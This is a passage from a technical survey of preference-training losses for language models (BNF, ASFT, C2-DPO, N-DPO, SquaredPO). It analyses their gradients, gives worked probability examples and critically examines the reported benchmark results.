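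That multiplier solves two problems from the earlier comparison of push-down terms. A comma with a reference probability of 0.98 starts with a push of 0.02, but unlikelihood would apply 0.98. A token with a reference probability of 0.01 starts with a push of 0.99, and the push halves each time the token's probability halves. A forward-KL anchor needed a weight above 50 to hold such a token, whereas BNF needs no anchor weight.

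### A capped odds ratio

The loss is simpler than its target distribution makes it look. A few lines of algebra, which Mao and colleagues do not give, show that its gradient at each position equals the gradient of the plain log-likelihood loss multiplied by

$$w_i=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{r_i/(1-r_i)}\right),$$

the token's odds under the policy relative to its odds under the reference model, capped at one. In the example, L's odds have dropped from 0.667 to 0.176, so $w=0.265$, and $0.265\times0.85=0.225$, as in the table. BNF is therefore a close relative of TOPR, the algorithm of Le Roux and colleagues, which multiplies the push on a bad response by a capped ratio of probabilities. BNF uses odds, works token by token and applies the weight to preferred responses as well.

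The part of the target that covers the other tokens turns the ratio of probabilities into a ratio of odds. Mao and colleagues call this part necessary, because without it the push would peak at $p=0.5$ instead of at the reference probability. Their argument applies only to tokens with a reference probability above one half, since the push on a token that starts lower fades either way. If a dispreferred token falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the push on it grows from 0.10 to 0.28 without this part, but shrinks to 0.06 with it. They support the design with these curves, not with a training run.

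The push against a dispreferred token weakens as its probability falls, but it doesn't stop at any probability above zero. Once the token is rare, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially as under the log-likelihood. This is slow enough to prevent a collapse in a short run, but nothing pushes the probability back up.

Applying the weight to preferred responses is harder to justify. Mao and colleagues reduce the influence of a token that has dropped far below its reference probability because they consider it outdated. But a preferred token can also lose probability because training pushes down a similar dispreferred response. If its reference probability is 0.5 and its current one is 0.1, fine-tuning would raise its score with a force of 0.9, while BNF raises it with a force of 0.1. Noise contrastive alignment instead strengthens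 its upward push when a preferred response loses probability. BNF prevents most of this loss by weakening the push on dispreferred tokens, but does little to reverse the loss that still occurs.

### Imitating the label and matching the rest

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a way to see what such a loss does to the other tokens. They write the target at a position as a mixture,

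$$Q=\gamma\,\delta_{y}+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi,$$

where $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the token in the data, $\gamma$ measures how far to trust that token, and the residual $\tilde\pi$ is a distribution over plausible alternatives. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss splits in two:

$$\mathrm{CE}(Q,\pi_\theta)=\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(\delta_y,\pi_\theta)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde\pi,\pi_\theta).$$

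The first part trains the policy to imitate the label, and the second trains it to match the residual. If the residual is the current policy, treated as a constant, the second part has zero gradient because the policy already matches itself. Multiplying the log-likelihood by a weight between zero and one is therefore equivalent to choosing $\gamma$ and using the current policy as the residual. If the residual is the reference model, the second part is a forward-KL anchor at that position.

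If W is a preferred token, $\gamma=0.5$ and the policy starts at the reference model, both choices of residual give the same first target of 0.60 for W, 0.20 for L, 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. With the reference model as residual, this target stays fixed, and training stops when the policy reaches it. With the policy as residual, the target has moved to 0.80, 0.10, 0.075 and 0.025 by the time the policy reaches the first one. It keeps moving until W has all the probability, so setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 only halves the speed at which the policy gets there.

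BNF's target fits this form exactly, with $\gamma=w_i$ and the current policy as the residual, so the loss does not anchor the other tokens to the reference model. In the example, A and B are at their reference values of 0.30 and 0.10 before the step against L, which raises A by about 3% and lowers B by about 2% per unit of learning rate. This happens because more of the lost probability goes to tokens that are already likely, which is a weaker form of the squeezing effect.

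Using the reference model as the residual would not help with dispreferred responses. BNF reverses the sign of the whole cross-entropy for them, so the policy would move away from the reference model as well as from the label. Keeping the anchor requires reversing only the label part, which gives PMPO's rejected-only objective applied token by token, with its threshold on $\beta$. The choice is therefore between a policy residual, which needs no threshold but leaves the probabilities of the other tokens unanchored, and a reference residual, which anchors them but needs a large enough $\beta$.

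Xie and colleagues study imitation of good demonstrations rather than preferences, but their experiments bear on the choice of residual. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that weights each token by its current probability, which uses the policy as the residual. Their method, Target-SFT, keeps that weight but uses a blend of the policy and a teacher model as the residual. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 16.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset, 32.9% with the weights and 38.1% with Target-SFT. Using the teacher alone as the residual gave 34.3%. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 38.6% with the weights and 47.7% with Target-SFT. A weight that shrinks on improbable tokens can thus suppress what the model has yet to learn, and a better residual offsets this.

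The comparison makes the residual look somewhat better than it is, because the teacher is an instruction-tuned model that adds knowledge. BNF is also less prone to this problem, since its weights are relative to the reference model and all start at one, even for improbable tokens. Xie and colleagues classify methods with a reference-model residual but do not test them, so their results do not show which of the two residuals is better for preference training.

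### Question answering and reasoning

Mao and colleagues tested BNF on three instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each training pair came from five responses sampled for the same UltraFeedback prompt. The response that a reward model scored highest was the preferred one, and the response it scored lowest was the dispreferred one. For the other methods, they used models that the developers of SimPO had already trained and tuned. For Gemma, only DPO and SimPO models existed.

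The table gives the quality score on Wild-Bench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and the length-controlled win rate against an early GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. The other columns show percentage accuracy on GSM8K, on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, on code reasoning (CRUX) and on a revised version of MMLU.

| Model | Method | Wild-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH | CRUX | MMLU |
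|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Start | 29.2 | 33.9 | 78.5 | 6.8 | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| | DPO | 39.5 | 60.4 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 31.8 | 56.4 |
| | SimPO | 37.2 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| | SLiC-HF | 33.2 | 49.1 | 66.6 | 8.3 | 33.9 | 61.4 |
| | IPO | 36.1 | 50.1 | 79.9 | 9.2 | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| | KTO | 34.7 | 45.4 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 38.9 | 63.7 |
| | CPO | 34.1 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 9.3 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
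| | BNF | 37.5 | 54.8 | 77.0 | 9.3 | 35.4 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Start | 25.6 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 3.9 | 25.1 | 53.0 |
| | DPO | 29.7 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 3.1 | 22.3 | 53.2 |
| | SimPO | 32.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 2.2 | 21.4 | 52.2 |
| | BNF | 31.1 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Start | 42.7 | 54.9 | 87.9 | 19.9 | 44.6 | 72.7 |
| | DPO | 53.2 | 77.3 | 88.5 | 20.2 | 44.3 | 72.8 |
| | SimPO | 53.3 | 72.6 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
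| | BNF | 53.2 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 72.7 |

BNF's advantage is clearest on Llama, which lost an average of 0.7 points on the four reasoning tests under BNF, 4.7 under DPO and 8.9 under SimPO. On Mistral, BNF and DPO have nearly the same reasoning average, but BNF gained more on question answering. On Gemma, BNF and DPO differ by less than two points on every test.

Mao and colleagues conclude that BNF has the lowest "alignment tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often accompanies preference training, but their table doesn't quite support this. IPO, KTO and CPO all left Llama with a higher reasoning average than it started with, so they had no tax there, although they gained less on question answering. BNF does have the best average rank across all the measures for each of the three models.

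Average ranks don't show the size of the differences. On Llama, DPO's standard win rate on Arena-Hard was 62.2% and BNF's was 52.1%, a gap of ten points that counts as two places in the ranking. Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. An earlier version of *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) included ORPO instead of CPO, and the same BNF scores gave an average rank of 2.88 on Llama, compared with 3.13 in the final version. It is fairer to describe BNF as a good compromise, close to the best methods on questions and close to the starting model on reasoning.

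To test their explanation of DPO's failures, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral and Llama on maths solutions, sampled 16 answers to each of 12,800 problems, and trained on correct and incorrect ones. DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly and then dropped sharply, whereas BNF and CPO avoided the collapse. Pang and colleagues had seen DPO gain six points on GSM8K with similar pairs, so it does not always fail in this setting. CPO's success also shows that a maximum-likelihood term is enough to prevent the collapse, though it adds a coefficient.

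An analysis of the trained Llama models fits the idea that BNF restrains large changes. Mao and colleagues compared the log-probability of each model's own answers to 1,000 Wild-Bench questions with the log-probability of the same answers under the reference model. The difference was smallest for BNF and largest for SimPO. The raw scores moved more under BNF than under DPO, but more evenly across tokens. Moving all scores at a position by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, which may explain why BNF changed the log-probabilities less than DPO despite moving the scores more.

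### Extra settings and paired data

BNF's formula has no $\beta$, no margin and no coefficient for a likelihood term, so the claim that it adds no hyperparameters is true. But it fixes some choices that other methods leave open, such as equal weight for preferred and dispreferred responses. Mao and colleagues still searched over batch sizes and learning rates, and chose a different learning rate for each model.

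The learning rate partly replaces $\beta$. On Llama, raising it from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-7}$ increased the Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 54.8 and lowered CRUX from 38.0 to 35.4 and GSM8K from 78.4 to 77.0. These changes are small, and Mao and colleagues interpret them as a sign of stability. But the loss has no optimum near the reference model, so how far the policy moves depends on the size and number of steps. The developer using BNF controls that distance by deciding when to stop training, whereas PMPO controls it through the weight of the anchor.

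The claim about unpaired data has better support. Mao and colleagues deleted one response at random from every pair. Llama trained on the remaining data scored 36.0 on Wild-Bench and 49.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 37.5 and 54.8 on the full data, and its GSM8K score rose to 80.1. KTO, which also accepts unpaired labels, scored lower on both question-answering tests in the main comparison.

They attribute the lower question-answering scores to the missing pairs, but the deletion also halved the number of responses. Training on half of the intact pairs would separate the two effects. They acknowledge that random deletion only simulates real unpaired feedback. It leaves roughly equal numbers of preferred and dispreferred responses, whereas a developer who collects complaints may have almost no preferred ones. BNF would then rely on its weakening penalty on dispreferred responses, with little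 or no likelihood training on preferred ones to keep the rest of the distribution stable. They also did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters, and are unsure whether the method would remain stable at 30 billion or more.

### Aligned supervised fine-tuning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, also give each response its own term, but use neither a target distribution nor a reference model. The name stands for aligned supervised fine-tuning. (Xie and colleagues use the same abbreviation for *anchored* supervised fine-tuning, a different method that does have the reference model as its residual.) With $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, the loss simplifies to

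$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-(1+\beta)\log P_w-\beta\log(1-P_l).$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, and the second is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole response. Wang and colleagues call this optimising absolute likelihoods because each term depends on one response, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the relation between two responses. The loss needs no contrast between the responses, though Wang and colleagues define and test it on pairs.

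They argue that the two terms balance each other. They differentiate with respect to the probabilities, which gives $1/P_w$ and $1/(1-P_l)$, and these become equal as $P_w$ approaches one and $P_l$ approaches zero. But no response of ordinary length has a probability near one. With respect to log-probabilities, the upward force is $1+\beta$ and the downward force is $\beta P_l/(1-P_l)$. On a whole response the downward force nearly vanishes, as with any unlikelihood term, and ASFT reduces to fine-tuning on the preferred response.

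The result changes if $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as in many implementations of such losses. The published code takes log-probabilities as inputs without specifying whether they are sums or averages. At $\beta=0.1$ and an average token probability of 0.9, the downward force is 0.9 and the upward force is 1.1. Wang and colleagues measured a larger likelihood margin between the two responses than under ORPO, which suggests that the push-down term had an effect, and so that they used averages.

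Even then, the same factor multiplies every token of the dispreferred response, harmless or mistaken, whereas BNF computes a separate factor for each token. ASFT also has no reference model, so it cannot be used to distinguish a response that training has made less probable from one that was improbable to begin with.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback with $\beta=0.1$, ASFT reached a win rate of 32.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.8% for DPO, 29.6% for IPO, 28.4% for ORPO and 21.9% for the starting model. ASFT's lead over DPO amounts to three or four of the 500 prompts, and which of the two scores higher on MT-Bench depends on the version of GPT-4 used as the judge. These figures are not comparable with those of Mao and colleagues, who used a different judge. ASFT's savings in time and memory are more certain. It cut training time by 13% and peak memory by 16.7% compared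 with methods that keep a reference model loaded.

Unlike BNF, ASFT leaves $\beta$ to the user. Wang and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 but know of no rule for choosing among them. They also found that ASFT makes more errors on maths problems, and suspect that the objective may not raise the likelihood of preferred solutions enough. The averaged form of the loss may explain this. At $\beta=0.1$, the downward force exceeds the upward one once the tokens of a dispreferred response have an average probability above about 92%. Worked solutions are predictable text, and a wrong one often shares most of its steps with a right one, so the loss would push down hardest on the responses that most resemble the preferred ones.

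## Holding the pair's combined probability near its reference value

BNF and ASFT give each response its own term, whereas Constrained Controlled DPO (C2-DPO) and related methods link the two responses in a pair, so that probability lost by the dispreferred response goes to the preferred one rather than to text no annotator has seen. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) arrived at this idea in *C2-DPO* by studying how much of RLHF's KL penalty remains in the DPO loss.

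### A penalty that covers only the dataset

RLHF penalises divergence over every response the policy might produce. Asadi and colleagues restrict the sum to $S_x$, the responses that the dataset contains for the prompt, usually just two:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

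At the optimum, every response in $S_x$ satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+C(x)$. The constant $C(x)$ differs from its RLHF value, $\beta\log Z(x)$, but it still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves exactly the DPO loss. The same loss therefore follows whether the penalty applies to two responses or to all of them.

The two problems have very different optima. In the four-output example, suppose that $\beta=1$, that W and A earn a reward of 1 while L and B earn 0, and that annotators have compared only W with L.

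| | W | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, penalty on all outputs | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Optimum, penalty on W and L only | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0 |

The odds of W against L are the same in both optima, so their DPO losses are equal. But under the restricted penalty, W's probability falls to about a third of its reference value, even though no output has a higher reward than W.

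A KL divergence over the whole distribution is never negative, but part of the sum can be. The term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is lowest, and negative, when $\pi$ is $1/e$ of the reference probability, or about 37%. A penalty restricted to the two dataset responses therefore rewards the policy for making both less likely, whereas the full KL would penalise it for the probability that moves to other responses. Asadi and colleagues prove that a dataset response, whether preferred or dispreferred, ends at no more than 37% of its reference probability whenever some response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward. This condition is easy to meet, since almost every possible response is outside the dataset.

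The log-probability can fall much further than that. It drops by $1 + g/\beta$, where $g$ is how far the response's reward falls below that of the best unseen response. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of one point lowers the log-probability by 11.

None of this proves that DPO training moves towards the restricted optimum. Training starts at the reference model and follows the gradient of a loss that is the same for both problems, so the loss alone cannot determine which optimum it moves towards. The theorem shows that the DPO loss does not rule out the fall, but explaining why the fall happens still requires the overlap between the two responses' gradients. Asadi and colleagues say only that their result hints at the reason.

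### Fixing the sum or the product

A DPO-style loss with a finite target settles the ratio between two probabilities, which is one equation in two unknowns. Asadi and colleagues add another equation:

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)=\varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. The right-hand side never changes during training, so the two probabilities cannot move in the same direction. Since the loss also raises the ratio in favour of the preferred response, that response has to rise and the other has to fall.

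With $\varphi(p)=p$, the constraint fixes the sum of the pair's probabilities. In the four-output example, W and L sum to 0.6, so a ratio of 3 to 1 gives 0.45 and 0.15. With $\varphi(p)=\log p$, the constraint fixes their product, here 0.08, and the same ratio gives 0.49 and 0.16. The pair's total is then 0.65, so the combined probability of A and B falls by 0.05. At ratios above about 10 to 1, no distribution satisfies the product constraint, because the probabilities of W and L would have to sum to more than 1. The sum constraint allows any ratio, but W can never exceed 0.6.

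In training, both constraints are soft. C2-DPO adds the squared violation to the DPO loss, which for the product gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

and for the sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

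Probabilities of long responses are too small for a computer to add directly, so the implementation uses the identity $\log(a+b)=\log a-\log\sigma(\log a-\log b)$. Both penalties need only the four log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

The product penalty pushes both responses with equal force, upwards if their log-ratios sum to less than zero and downwards if they sum to more. It adds nothing at the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero. Mouiche and Bahi measured falls under DPO of 11.90 for the preferred response and 26.35 for the dispreferred one. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO then pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with a force of 0.019 each. With $\lambda=0.0002$, the value in the C2-DPO experiments, the penalty adds an upward force of 0.015 to both, which leaves 0.034 up and 0.004 down. Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of upward to downward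 force decides whether both responses fall. The penalty raises this ratio while the log-ratios sum to less than zero and lowers it when they sum to more. A maximum-likelihood term with a fixed coefficient does not correct itself in this way and can push both responses too high.

On whole responses, the sum penalty works differently because the sum of two tiny probabilities nearly equals the larger one. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are $-110$ for the preferred response and $-100$ for the dispreferred one. As the dispreferred response falls, the preferred one has to rise by almost 10 to replace it. If the values are swapped, the preferred response already supplies nearly all of the sum, so the penalty holds it at $-100$ and barely constrains the dispreferred one. In both cases, the product penalty at $\rho_\theta=30$ favours a rise of 15 for the preferred response and a fall of 15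 for the dispreferred one.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge answers to 200 test prompts, averaging over ten random seeds. They tested four versions of C2-DPO, using either the sum or the product with either a squared or an absolute-value penalty. All four beat DPO in direct comparison, and the product versions did best. On MT-Bench, the product versions also scored higher than DPO and three other methods designed to stop the fall in likelihood: Cal-DPO, SPPO (roughly Cal-DPO without its DPO term) and DPOP, which penalises a preferred response only when it drops below its reference probability. C2-DPO also beat DPO on OLMo-13B, and on GPT-J for summarising Reddit posts.

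The product version did better even though it doesn't preserve the pair's total probability, which suggests that keeping the two responses' probabilities from falling together matters more than conserving their total. However, Asadi and colleagues used the same untuned $\lambda$ for all four versions, and the same $\lambda$ doesn't penalise violations of the sum and the product equally.

### Averaging over the length of the response

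*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which appeared at ICML 2026, begins with the same sum penalty and then replaces each probability by $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{R}=\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

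N-DPO adds this term to a DPO loss modified to average over length, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO, which already averages over length. Because of this term, N-SimPO needs a reference model, unlike SimPO.

Averaging prevents the more probable response from dominating the sum and reduces the effect of length. However, the penalty no longer literally conserves probability, since two responses with geometric means of 0.7 and 0.6 have a "total" of 1.3. If both have 200 tokens and the means move to 0.75 and 0.55, the penalty is still zero, but the preferred response is about a million times as probable as before. In effect, N-DPO limits how far the probability of a typical token in the pair can rise or fall.

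The paper explains the penalty as a substitute for the partition function $Z(x)$, which cancels out of the DPO loss. In its illustration, training lowers the unnormalised likelihoods of two compared outputs and leaves that of an unseen third output unchanged, so rescaling raises the third output's probability. However, a softmax output always sums to one, so no loss has to enforce this. The penalty instead supplies information about the absolute level of the two probabilities, which DPO lacks.

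### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens in a response lose likelihood. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and compared each token's log-probability with its reference value. Most changes were between $-2.5$ and $2.5$, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. A fall of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, even if the probabilities of the other tokens barely change.

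Their summary figures for two other models allow an estimate of the share. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of some 58,700 tokens counted as outliers. Their average change was $-4.09$, compared with $-0.30$ over all tokens, so they account for about 68% of the net fall. On OLMo-7B-SFT, the outliers also account for about 68%, though they make up only 1.8% of the tokens. Over half of Mistral's outliers were fragments of words, and many others were punctuation or common words such as "the". OLMo's included almost 200 line breaks and 37 end-of-text markers. Meta had excluded some formatting tokens from its DPO loss because of conflicts of this sort.

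The penalty pushes all tokens of both responses in the same direction, up if the normalised total has fallen and down if it has risen. It pushes hardest on improbable tokens. The push on the score of a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$ times a factor common to the response, so a token with probability 0.001 gets about ten times the push of one with probability 0.9. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* overstates this difference by describing the push as inversely proportional to a token's probability, which would make the ratio 900. The gradient of a softmax probability is itself proportional to that probability, which cancels the inverse factor.

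On Llama, N-DPO made the largest falls much smaller and barely altered the overall distribution of changes. The results were less favourable on the other two models. On Mistral, the outliers under N-DPO averaged $-6.02$, and the lowest change was $-40.3$, compared with $-22.6$ under DPO. On OLMo, N-DPO raised the lowest change from $-57.4$ to $-27.9$ but produced more outlier tokens. The chosen learning rate for N-DPO was about three times DPO's on every model, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

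### What the penalty gains and costs

Im and colleagues then compared text quality with general ability. In the table, the quality score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. The benchmark column gives the change from the starting model in average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. "DPO + likelihood" is DPO with a maximum-likelihood term.

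| Method | Mistral-7B: quality | Benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B: quality | Benchmarks | OLMo-7B: quality | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18.2 | | 18.8 | | 4.5 | |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.8 | 21.7 | −3.3 | 9.0 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −1.0 | 25.0 | +3.0 | 9.9 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | −3.3 | 26.7 | +1.1 | 5.2 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 | −3.4 | 25.5 | +3.7 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| DPO + likelihood | 20.1 | +3.9 | 4.1 | +0.5 | 2.7 | −4.9 |
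| DPOP | 18.2 | +0.8 | 15.9 | +1.4 | 4.4 | +1.3 |

N-DPO improves on DPO in both quality and benchmark performance for all three models. Llama's quality rises by 15% in relative terms, although the paper's abstract reports a gain above 20%. With SimPO, the penalty tends to trade quality against benchmark performance. It lowers Llama's quality by about one point and raises its benchmark score by 2.6 points, makes almost no difference to Mistral, and raises OLMo's quality by 3.5 points while lowering its benchmark score by four.

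N-DPO differs from DPO in its averaging and its penalty, and an ablation separates the two. With averaging but no penalty ($\lambda=0$), the quality scores were 20.2 on Mistral, 28.5 on Llama and 7.3 on OLMo. The penalty raised them to 22.1, 29.4 and 8.0, a modest gain of 0.7 to 1.9 points. These N-DPO scores also differ by up to 4.4 points from those for the same method in the main comparison, which makes gains of one or two points hard to rely on.

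The poor results for the maximum-likelihood term may also be unreliable. Llama with the term has a quality score of 4.1, far below the starting model's, whereas Pang and colleagues and Meta both found the term useful. The paper also reports two different scores for Llama with the term on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4% in one table and 93.5% in another. The comparison with N-DPO may therefore involve a badly tuned or mislabelled run.

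The penalty also made the policy slightly better at judging responses. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which training raised the average log-probability of the annotator's preferred response more than that of the other response. On UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 74.7% under DPO to 77.2% under N-DPO for Llama and from 71.1% to 73.3% for OLMo. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, Llama gained almost seven points, while on Anthropic's dialogue data it lost about one. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.025 and 0.1 changed N-DPO's UltraFeedback accuracy by less than 1.5 points on any model, so the extra setting is easy to choose, at least by this measure.

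### Replacing the divergence

An added penalty always brings a coefficient with it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, an ICLR 2026 paper that shares several researchers with C2-DPO, change the divergence in the RLHF objective instead. Writing $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probability ratio of a response, an f-divergence has the form

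$$D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t),\qquad f(1)=0.$$

The reverse KL is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. Under suitable conditions on $f$, the derivation of DPO goes through unchanged and gives

$$\mathcal{L}_f=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and the dispreferred response.

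Earlier work had required a convex $f$, that is, one that curves upwards everywhere. Pipano and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. For a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the problem stays tractable exactly when

$$\lim_{t\to0^+}f'(t)=-\infty.$$

The derivation recovers the difference between two rewards by equating the marginal benefit of giving either response more probability. That equation can fail if the optimal policy gives one of them zero probability. A penalty function with an infinitely steep slope at zero prevents this, because a small enough increase from zero probability then always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. The function $\frac12(t-1)^2$ has a slope of only $-1$ at zero, so a low enough reward can make it optimal to drop a response entirely.

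Their condition on displacement also comes from restricting the penalty to the dataset. As with the reverse KL, the restricted problem leads to the same loss as the full one. Suppose $f$ has a unique minimum at $c\le1$ and some unseen response has an equal or higher reward. The restricted optimum then gives the dataset response at most $c$ times its reference probability, because moving probability to the unseen response lowers the penalty until $t$ reaches $c$. The value of $c$ is 0.37 for the reverse KL and 0.57 for χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at 1 or above.

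They prove that this property is necessary but not sufficient for preventing the fall. With the minimum at 1, lowering a response's probability below its reference value no longer reduces the divergence penalty, but the restricted optimum still moves probability to unseen responses with higher rewards. With $f(t)=\frac12(\log t)^2$ and $\beta=1$, a dataset response whose reward is one point below that of the best unseen response ends at 57% of its reference probability, compared with 14% under the reverse KL.

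That function is the one they test. It isn't convex, but it meets both conditions, and its slope is $f'(t)=(\log t)/t$, so the loss, SquaredPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w-\frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\Big)\Big].$$

Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$, equal to $\beta/t$ for each response. When a preferred response becomes less probable, its $\beta/t$ grows and counteracts the fall.

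Apart from the sigmoid's weight, the gradient's push on a response is proportional to $(1-\log t)/t$. A preferred response whose log-probability has fallen by 1 receives 5.4 times the initial upward push. If its log-probability has risen by 1, the push is zero, and beyond that the loss pushes the response back down. DPO has no such ceiling. The same factor multiplies the downward push on a dispreferred response, so the adaptive $\beta$ does not in itself favour the preferred one. However, the sigmoid saturates much sooner than in DPO. At $\beta=0.01$ and with the preferred response unchanged, the downward push drops below 1% of its initial strength once the dispreferred response has lost about 5.5 in log-probability, whereas DPO's push has barely weakened by then. SquaredPO therefore protects the preferred response largely by stopping the dispreferred one's decline early.

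### SquaredPO over four epochs

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using a parameter-efficient method and $\beta=0.01$ for every loss. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the starting model's, and the table gives the win rates.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
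| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO got much worse with further training, while SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO's win rate was close to the 50% that a copy of the starting model would get, so it had improved very little. This fits its gradient, which keeps both responses close to their reference probabilities. DPO's best result, after one epoch, was hardly better, so this experiment doesn't show whether SquaredPO would limit learning on a task with more room for improvement. After one epoch the two methods performed about equally on other benchmarks, with length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned the settings for their own loss.

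The effect on likelihood is clearer. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses that fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The difference also appeared when Pipano and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where the shares were 35.6% and 1.6%. Both models are small or old by now, and the researchers list the narrow range of models, datasets and competing methods among their limitations.

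### Responses outside the pair

Keeping the pair's total probability fixed also fixes the total for all other responses, but not how it is divided among them. In the four-output example, a policy with 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss and sum penalty as one with 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.35, even though the second has moved most of A's probability to B. A forward-KL anchor with a weight of 2 would add 0.82 to the second policy's loss. In the restricted problem behind C2-DPO, the optimum can even give an unseen response zero probability. Replacing the reverse KL with another f-divergence still doesn't control how the other responses divide their probability, because the resulting loss contains only the two responses in the pair.

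Two whole responses of 200 tokens may together hold less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the probability, so losing all of it would barely affect the rest of the distribution. Holding the pair's total steady can therefore protect other text only through the model parameters that affect both. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements give some evidence of this, since unrelated responses lost far less log-probability under Cal-DPO than under DPO. Cal-DPO pulls the implied rewards of the two responses towards $+\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, which sum to zero, so a policy that reaches its targets also satisfies C2-DPO's product constraint. Restricting two responses can evidently steady many others, although Cal-DPO also fixes the size of the margin, which C2-DPO leaves to the DPO loss.

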